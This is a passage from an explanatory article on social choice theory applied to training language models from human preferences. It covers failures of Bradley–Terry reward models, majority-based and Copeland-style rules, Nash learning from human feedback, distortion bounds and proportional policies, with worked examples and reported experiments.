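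(The published proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above c′. Weights of 1 and K produce the right ranking if K is greater than 1/δ. Nasipuri and colleagues also mention an incorrect value in the proof and agree that the theorem stands.)

The reward model can make the same mistake on responses that differ much more than c and c′, which are almost identical and have scores only 0.04 apart. In a linear model, the direction of the difference between two responses determines which one is preferred. A new response with features (−2, 1) differs from c in the same direction as c′ does, but by 20 times as much. All three annotators would prefer it to c by a wide margin, but its fitted score is −0.76, so the reward model gives it only a 32% chance of beating c.

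### Why a large comparison outweighs a small one

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) isolate the cause with a single voter whose weights are (0.1, 1). Three new responses, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01), score 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the voter ranks them a, c, b. The reward model's weights are required to have length 1, so θ₁² + θ₂² = 1.

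| Weights | Loss on a over b | Loss on a over c | Loss on c over b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, about (1, 0.004) | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.32 |
| Voter's own, scaled to length 1 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.689 | 1.98 |

The best fit ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. Because b and c are so close together, correcting their order would reduce the loss on that pair by less than 0.01, but it would require the second weight to exceed the first, which would shrink a's lead over both. Any weight vector of length 1 that ranks c above b has a total loss of at least 1.49.

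Without the limit on length, the learned ranking would match this voter's preferences, because multiplying the voter's own weights by a large enough number widens every gap in the right direction and brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

Ordinary training may set no such limit, but disagreement among annotators creates one. If two annotators prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, the total loss on the pair is 2 log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) + log(1 + eᵍ), where g is x's lead. This loss is lowest when g = log 2, or about 0.69, and grows without bound as g moves away in either direction. If the annotators disagree along enough different directions, no weight can become very large. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a budget. Comparisons that point in common directions, or between responses that lie far apart, have the most influence on how it is divided among the weights. A unanimous comparison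 between two similar responses may have almost no influence.

With two features, the Bradley–Terry fit can fail in this way on three responses only if they lie on a line. If they don't, two weights can produce any pattern of score gaps among them, so the scores are as unconstrained as in the idealised case. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit can violate the Pareto condition with four responses.

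### Rules that use only majorities

A possible remedy is to train only on the majority's answer for each pair, as many companies already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for any loss function that never decreases and takes some value below ℓ(0). If some weights agree with every majority, multiplying them by a large number brings the loss close to its minimum, because no opposing votes remain to penalize large weights. Any other ranking gets at least one majority preference wrong, and that pair alone adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss. In the six-response example, the trained model would return the majority ranking, with c′ above c.

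The Pareto condition can still fail whatever the loss function. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates the condition for some profile. Their proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. The ninth, which we call the star, is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

1. No weights can rank the star first. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always less than the size of the largest weight. One of the other eight responses has a score equal to that size.
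2. Suppose that majorities prefer the star to every other response. The rule must still rank some response above the star.
3. For each response that the rule could put there, Ge and colleagues construct a profile of five voters who all prefer the star to that response. The majority directions are the same in all these profiles.
4. A rule that uses only majority directions returns the same ranking for all of them, so in at least one it overrules all five voters.

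In one of these profiles, one voter ranks the positive response for feature 2 first, two voters rank the one for feature 3 first, and two rank the one for feature 4 first. All five rank the star second. Nobody ranks the positive response for feature 1 first, so everyone prefers the star to it. But we can't infer this from the majority directions alone.

The same problem affects Copeland's rule, which gives an alternative one point for each majority win. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition when any ranking is possible. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has more points. In the linear setting, however, there may be no weights that produce the Copeland ranking.

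Ge and colleagues therefore fill the positions one at a time, using only weights that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the most Copeland points among those that such weights can rank first. Second place goes to the best remaining response that can come second given that choice, and so on. In the profile with the star, the positive responses for features 1 and 2 have the most points after the star, with six each. Everyone prefers the star to the positive response for feature 1, so the rule cannot rank that response first, and the positive response for feature 2 wins.

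To check whether suitable weights exist, the rule solves a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For every pair in which x must rank above y, the inequality is

θ · x ≥ θ · y + 1.

Requiring a lead of 1 excludes no ranking, because scaling up the weights widens every gap. In the six-response example, weights of 20 and 60 satisfy the inequalities for the majority ranking, with c′ ahead of c by exactly 1. The rule may have to test every remaining response for each position, so six responses need at most 21 tests, and the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

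The new rule satisfies both the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority ranks a response first, the rule does too, and moving the winner up someone's ranking never makes it lose. The rule shares a drawback with Copeland's ordinary rule: two groups of voters that would each get the same ranking separately may get a different one together. The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the majority's preference between each pair of responses, not complete rankings, and a company could estimate these from a sample. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform current training methods.

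### Principles as voters

Unanimity among many annotators is rare. If annotators chose by independent coin tosses, three would agree on one pair in four and ten on one pair in 512. Halpern and colleagues accept this but consider the condition worth studying, because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest consensus voters can express.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto efficiency matters more when the voters are written principles. Anthropic has asked annotators to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its Constitutional AI method uses a written list of principles to guide comparisons. A handful of principles are quite likely to rank two responses the same way. If the reward model violates Pareto efficiency, a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. The assumption of linear voters is also more plausible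 for principles, since some evidence suggests that language models represent certain high-level concepts as directions among their features. The case for non-dictatorship is weaker for principles than for people, because no person loses their say when one principle always prevails. A company might reasonably want harmlessness to prevail whenever it conflicts with humour.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists with more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree. Suppose x measures helpfulness and y harmlessness, and helpfulness has two votes to harmlessness's one. Most of the responses lie on lines along which harmlessness falls by two units for each extra unit of helpfulness. With the reward −x − y, one step along a line raises x by 1 and lowers y by 2, so the reward rises by 1. The more helpful responses on each line therefore get higher rewards, as the majority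 prefers, even though the formula subtracts for both qualities.

A response at (0.001, 0.001) is slightly better by both principles than one at (0, 0), but the reward −x − y ranks it lower. For polynomials of degree k, Hollender and Kraiczy place k + 1 responses on each of k lines, at positions where −x − y reproduces the best possible scores, so that no other polynomial of that degree fits as well. If the last two responses are close enough together, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y and ranks them in the wrong order.

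For a polynomial of degree k, the construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear formula and 112 for degree 10. The failure depends on the formula being too simple for the number of responses. For any fixed set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can produce any scores, and the Bradley–Terry fit then agrees with the annotators whenever they are unanimous.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and outputs zero if the sum is negative. For every number of units from two upwards, there is a finite limit on the size of the parameters under which the best-fitting network can violate the Pareto condition. The number of responses in the construction grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks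 and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Spreading the comparisons evenly

The failure occurs because some comparisons have more influence than others, so another remedy is to balance the data. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and all have the same length. A linear reward model trained on this dataset satisfies the Pareto condition for a wide class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry, as long as at least two voters have weights that point in different directions. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs nobody has compared.

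With such even data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the voter's own weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the model ranks x below y although everyone prefers x. Reflecting θ in the plane perpendicular to x − y keeps its length the same but reduces its angle to every voter's weights, so every voter's loss falls. This reflection is a Pareto improvement in the voters' losses rather than their preferences, and it shows that θ was not the best fit.

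Even if directions are even, the condition can fail when comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, and this can happen with only two voters whose votes have different weights. Engineers can easily fix the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before they compute the loss. Evening out the directions is harder because a typical set of features has hundreds of dimensions. Engineers could give more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collect more of them, but Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet know how many comparisons would be enough.

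Even ideal data does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this condition is desirable. If 51% of the votes favor one direction and 49% favor another, the condition requires the model to follow the 51% completely, and to reverse completely if two percentage points of the votes switch. In many applications, a compromise between the two directions seems better.

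### How often violations occur

These theorems concern constructed examples. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some of the few measurements on real rankings, and they propose an algorithm that needs no assumption about how voters form their preferences. The Copeland-based rule relies on such an assumption, and it returns nothing if no weights respect every unanimous preference.

Their starting point is to add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. For the single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 cannot rank the middle response first, but it can if that response receives a slack of 1.001. One linear program finds the weights and corrections with the smallest total slack, subject to two requirements:

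- In every unanimous pair, the preferred response must lead by at least a small fixed margin.
- The same must hold for every majority preference, except for some that the method drops to break cycles. The method never drops a unanimous preference.

The corrected scores always satisfy the Pareto condition. But a new response has no correction, so a reward model must score it with the weights alone. A second program therefore adds a penalty for every pair on which the weights alone do not provide the margin.

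Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses a language model to write statements that might help people find common ground. The dataset contains 2,710 elections, each with five people ranking four statements. Each trial drew 500 elections, containing 2,000 statements in total, and described each statement by 768 features.

| | Bradley–Terry | New method |
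|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these together | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Each trial had 500 elections with four statements each, which gives 3,000 pairs, so roughly 750 were unanimous. The Bradley–Terry model reversed about 17 of these and the new method about 3. Violations therefore occur outside constructed examples, but the reward model overruled a bare majority far more often than a unanimous group.

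The advantage shown in the table for unanimous pairs did not hold consistently. When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the features to fewer dimensions, the Bradley–Terry model often reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the new method did.

| Statements | Features | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| 400 | 50 | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 400 | 75 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| 400 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
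| 2,000 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 2,000 | 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The new method still reversed fewer preferences overall in each of these tests. Its total penalty includes both unanimous and narrow majorities, so it may reverse a unanimous preference to avoid reversing several narrow majorities.

The Bradley–Terry figures may also overstate the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the fitting after at most 100 rounds. The one-voter example shows that an explicit limit on the weights can cause violations by itself. However, all the rates describe pairs the models trained on. They do not measure how often either model would overrule a unanimous preference between new statements, which is what matters once a company uses the model to train a policy.

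In both sets of tests, violations became rarer as the number of features rose. This fits the theory, because a linear model with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent.

### What richer features can and cannot repair

More features help with unanimity, but they cannot make a group's preferences consistent. Jing Dong and colleagues, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two problems. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair. The difference splits into two parts:

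excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from responses that have the same features. These responses must get the same score even if every annotator prefers one of them, so features that are too coarse can directly break the Pareto condition. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features preserve but no set of scores can match, such as a majority cycle.

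Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match these shares, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69. But the three differences around the cycle must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which adds about 0.057 per pair to the loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, this added loss is entirely agreement cost.

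If coarser features make the first and third responses look the same, their comparisons with the second response are averaged. Two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, but only a third prefer the third to the second, so the average is even and equal scores match it perfectly. The agreement cost disappears, but the same 0.057 per pair becomes embedding loss, so the coarser features hide the cycle without improving the model's predictions.

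Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and judgements of chatbot conversations. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that a richer representation can be worse. But if richer features preserve every distinction that the coarser ones make, a reward model can produce the same scores as before without using the additions. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its total loss cannot be higher. In that case, an intermediate optimum must come from limited data or imperfect fitting, both of which are normal in practice.

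Many companies train the features together with the weights, but this doesn't guarantee the right balance. Dong and colleagues studied a process that repeatedly refits the reward model and then shifts the supply of responses towards those with high scores. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is certain to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same score, so that the reward model no longer ranks them.

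## Language model policies as lotteries over responses

Companies release a policy, not a reward model. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the standards for lotteries apply to it. One such standard, ex post efficiency, requires that a response have zero probability if there is another response that everyone prefers to it. Reward training can produce a policy that fails this standard even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

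### A correct ranking and an inefficient policy

Suppose a prompt has two responses and every annotator prefers the first. The base model outputs the first with a probability of 10% and the second with 90%. The reward model ranks them correctly, with a gap of 1 between their scores, and the tilt strength β is also 1. Training multiplies the odds of the first response by e, or about 2.72, so the trained policy outputs the second with probability

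0.9 / (0.1 × 2.72 + 0.9) ≈ 0.77.

Users get the second response, which nobody prefers, more than 75% of the time. The first response becomes more likely than the second only if β exceeds 2.2. β must reach about 6.8 to bring the second response's probability below 1%, and no finite β brings it to zero.

Whether this is inefficient depends on which policies count as feasible. Training penalizes a policy more the further it is from the base model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each response's probability. Among policies no further from the base model than the trained one, none gives the first response a higher probability, so everyone gets the best lottery available within that limit.

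Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons for a limit. A preference model may be most accurate for the kind of responses it learned from, and a company may want to stay close to a policy it knows to be safe. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* objects that the result is a compromise between what annotators want and a model that only predicts text. The penalty is a useful safeguard if the reward model is wrong, but in this example the reward model is right, so the penalty only makes everyone worse off.

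### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed to train the policy without scores. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, first fits a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts P(x, y), the share of people who prefer x to y. Two policies can then compete. Each produces a response, and policy π beats policy π′ with probability

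P(π, π′) = Σ π(x) · π′(y) · P(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and identical responses count as half a win each. Training looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching.

For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, this policy is a maximal lottery. The majority margin of x over y, as a share of all annotators, is 2P(x, y) − 1. So π wins at least half the time against π′ exactly when its expected majority margin over π′ is at least zero. A lottery that does so against every other lottery is maximal by definition. *Jackpot!* proves that the result still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random.

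In the earlier example with a sharp joke, a mild joke and a refusal, reward training favours the mild joke, although three of the five annotators rank the sharp one first. Nash learning without a penalty always outputs the sharp joke, which is the Condorcet winner. The frequency of refusals in the data does not affect this result, because an ideal preference model predicts each pair separately. Adding exact copies of a response does not affect it either, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are. For instance, if 50.1% of annotators prefer a reworded sharp joke to the original, the new wording can take over all of the original's probability.

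The policy that Nash learning produces also changes less abruptly when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of people. The first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Size of the three groups | Reward training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
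| 32%, 34%, 34% | A 100% | A 34%, B 34%, C 32% |
| 35%, 32.5%, 32.5% | B 100% | A 32.5%, B 32.5%, C 35% |

### What the penalty does to Nash learning

In practice, Nash learning also penalises distance from the base model. Each player's payoff becomes

(probability of winning) − τ × (KL divergence from the base model),

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas a prompt can have several maximal lotteries. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better actions more often but not always. At the equilibrium, the probability of each response y is proportional to

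(probability under the base model) × exp(P(y, π) / τ),

where P(y, π) is how often y beats a response from the policy itself.

The penalty makes Nash learning inefficient in the same way as reward training. In the first example, everyone prefers the first of the two responses, so its win rate against the policy is always 0.5 higher than the second's. With τ = 1, training multiplies the first response's odds by only e^0.5, about 1.65, and the second keeps a probability of 85%. Nash learning gains the efficiency of maximal lotteries, and their guarantee to elect a Condorcet winner, only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

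Munos and colleagues approximated the equilibrium with an algorithm that repeatedly trains the policy against a blend of itself and the base model. They tested it on text summarisation, using PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. Summaries from the best version beat those from reward training 60% of the time. They did not claim this proves Nash learning is better, because the two methods used different learned models and they had not tuned the settings for each.

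### How common are cycles among annotators?

The two methods differ most when majority preferences cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, scores can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They also prove that cycles are almost certain when there are many responses. Their theorem assumes that

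- at least three annotators each have a strict ranking of all the responses;
- each annotator draws that ranking independently from the same Luce model, which fills the places from the top down and picks each remaining response with a probability proportional to its weight;
- the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers as the list of responses grows.

The probability that no cycle exists then shrinks exponentially with the number of responses. The probability of a Condorcet winner also shrinks, but more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so a list a hundred times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely. Without ties, Nash learning with no penalty outputs a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning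 can preserve minority preferences where reward training collapses to one response.

The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a Luce model, an annotator prefers x to y with probability equal to x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights (the Bradley–Terry formula). If the weights differ and enough people vote on a fixed list of responses, the majority almost certainly prefers the higher-weight response in every pair, so there is no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few annotators judge a great many responses. A policy that mixes responses because of such cycles reflects sampling noise rather than lasting disagreement in the population.

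Lasting cycles require groups with different views, as in the three-group example. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. As evidence of cycles in real data, they cite a 2001 paper, which predates the annotation of chatbot responses.

### A test with three colours

*Jackpot!* tested both methods on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. Each experiment used 2,048 comparisons drawn from its own invented population.

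| Population | Reward training | Nash-style training |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank blue, red, green; two rank red, green, blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| A Condorcet cycle | One colour, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the cycle, the three colours have equal Borda scores, so chance differences in training determined which one the reward-trained model named. The experiments confirm that, with single-word answers and known preferences, training can reach the policies the theory predicts.

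*Jackpot!* takes the first two rows as evidence that Nash-style training satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. But blue is a Condorcet winner in both rows. Removing a colour from the cycle would have changed the odds between the other two colours, as removing a building did in the town example.

### Distortion

Winning comparisons is not the same as making people better off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average welfare a policy can lose because training uses only comparisons. They assume that every user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The number η, called the inverse temperature, is higher the more reliably people choose what they like better. The distortion of a method is the largest possible value, over all populations, of

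(highest average utility that any policy could achieve) / (average utility of the trained policy).

Suppose η = 5. For 19% of users, the sharp joke has utility 1 and the mild joke 0. For the other 81%, the mild joke has utility 0.1 and the sharp joke 0. Users in the first group pick the sharp joke 99% of the time, while those in the second pick the mild joke only 62% of the time. Because the second group is much larger, the mild joke still wins 50.5% of all comparisons. Without a penalty, both reward training and Nash learning then always output the mild joke, for an average utility of 0.081. Always outputting the sharp joke would give 0.19, more than twice as much.

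The comparisons do reflect how strongly people feel, but only up to a point. A user with ten times the utility gap is not ten times as far from an even split. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.5 for η = 5. For large η, the bounds are approximately as follows.

| Method | No limit on distance from the base model | With a limit |
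|---|---|---|
| Reward training | At least η, at most a multiple of η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | η/2 | η/2 |

Nash learning therefore attains the best possible rate, even when the policy must stay near the base model. In that case, Gölz and colleagues compare it only with policies under the same limit. Reward training does much worse under this limit, and its distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed η if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. One likely reason is that the limit makes the policy depend on the sizes of the score gaps, not just on which response scores highest, and those gaps can be a very poor measure of how much people care.

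These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less. The definition also assumes that utilities are comparable between people. Average utility can be high even when a group gets nothing it wants. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion at the level of groups.

### Giving each group its share

If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, reward training and Nash learning without a penalty both output it every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the other 49% to see their favourite too. They group people by first choice and ask for four properties:

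- **Monotonicity:** if a response moves up in someone's ranking, its probability does not fall.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers x to y, the policy gives x at least as high a probability as y.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each group's favourite gets at least α times the group's share of the population. The factor α may depend on the profile but must be above zero.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** if one group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that rises in a straight line with the group's size and reaches 100% only for a group that includes everyone.

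This version of Pareto efficiency is much weaker than ex post efficiency. A policy that splits its output evenly between a good response and one that everyone considers worse would satisfy the weaker version. The trained policy in the first example fails even that, because it gives the unanimously preferred response a probability of 23% and the other 77%.

Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and outputs their favourite, has all four properties, with α equal to 1. But it requires people's favourites, which comparisons do not reveal. Suppose that in one population, a third of people have each of the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB, and in another, two-thirds have ABC and one-third have CBA. In both, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. Random dictatorship outputs B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second, but no method that uses only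 the comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to put an upper bound on the size of each group. Anyone whose favourite is x picks x over every rival, so the share of people who favour x cannot exceed x's lowest win rate against any other response. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to this lowest win rate. Here the rates are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the policy outputs A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. In both populations, every group's favourite gets a probability of at least three-quarters of the group's share.

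If everyone ranks one response below another, the lower-ranked response has a lowest win rate of zero, so the policy never outputs it. This makes the rule ex post efficient, a stronger property than its own Pareto condition. A group with share w of the population can misreport its preferences to raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 60% for a group of 20%. Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which a third of the population can raise its favourite's probability close to 100% under Nash learning.

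The guarantee of proportionality weakens as the number of responses grows. If there are 100 responses and every comparison splits 50–50, the policy gives each response a probability of 1%, even if half the population ranks one of them first and the other half ranks it last. The half that ranks it first then sees it a fiftieth as often as the group's size would justify. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee more in every case.

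Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a rule that always outputs the Condorcet winner never outputs the response that the other 40% prefer. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses whose lowest win rate against any other response is higher. At its extreme, the policy outputs only the response that ranks highest on this measure, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

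The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. For the language model tests, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups in proportions of 80% and 20%. In one test the groups differed in whether they wanted a friendly or unfriendly style, and in the other they differed in their level of education. Both language model tests compared the rule with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of reward training without a separate reward model. Win rates are against random choice for the films and against the original model for the text.

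| Test | Method | Win rate | α achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Reward training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Text, style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| Text, style | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Text, education | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Text, education | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |

With the films, proportionality lowered the win rate by nearly 18 percentage points. With text, it lowered the win rate by less than one point, but the gain was also smaller. Kim and colleagues attribute the small differences to errors in how GPT-4.1 sorted responses into groups, and they consider how to measure proportionality accurately in language models an open problem.

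### Mixtures of reward models

A company can also keep the disagreement by training several reward models, usually one for each group of annotators. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method, developed by some of the same researchers, that needs no groups. It fits a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices on each pair of responses match the annotators'. If 60% of annotators prefer x to y, for example, models with 60% of the total weight should score x higher. Each model has a consistent ranking, even if the majority preferences cycle.

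If the match is exact, the mixture respects unanimity, because a preference that all annotators share must hold in every model. But the mixture may not be unique. In the example with two populations, both sets of rankings match the comparisons exactly, but B is someone's favourite in only one of them. Kim and colleagues describe their rule as one way to choose a solution to this problem.

The company can draw one of the models at random for each answer, which works like random dictatorship with models in place of people. It can also show users several answers, combine the answers into a consensus statement, or pick the model that best fits each user. The last option gives a minority what it wants without directly making the majority worse off. Halpern and colleagues warn that close personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

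### What a minority gets and what the majority pays

The example about jokes shows how far apart the methods are when there is no penalty and each produces one policy for everyone.

| Method | Sharp joke, favourite of three annotators | Mild joke, favourite of two |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 40% |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% |
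| Exact mixture, one model drawn at random | 60% | 40% |

In this example, reward training favours the minority at the majority's expense. With only two responses, the majority's preferred one would always win. When there is a Condorcet winner, the majority loses nothing under Nash learning and the minority gets nothing. The last three methods give the minority its exact share, so 40% of the time the majority does not get its favourite joke.

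The last three differ when a compromise is available. Suppose half the population ranks three responses ACB and the other half BCA. Random dictatorship never outputs the compromise, C, and neither does an exact mixture of those two rankings. The proportional rule outputs each response a third of the time, so each half gets its favourite less often than its size would justify, but also gets its least favourite less often than under random dictatorship.

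Giving each view a share of the output works better for questions of taste than for questions of fact. If 5% of annotators believe a false claim, a proportional policy may repeat it in up to 5% of its answers, and everyone who receives one of those answers is worse off.
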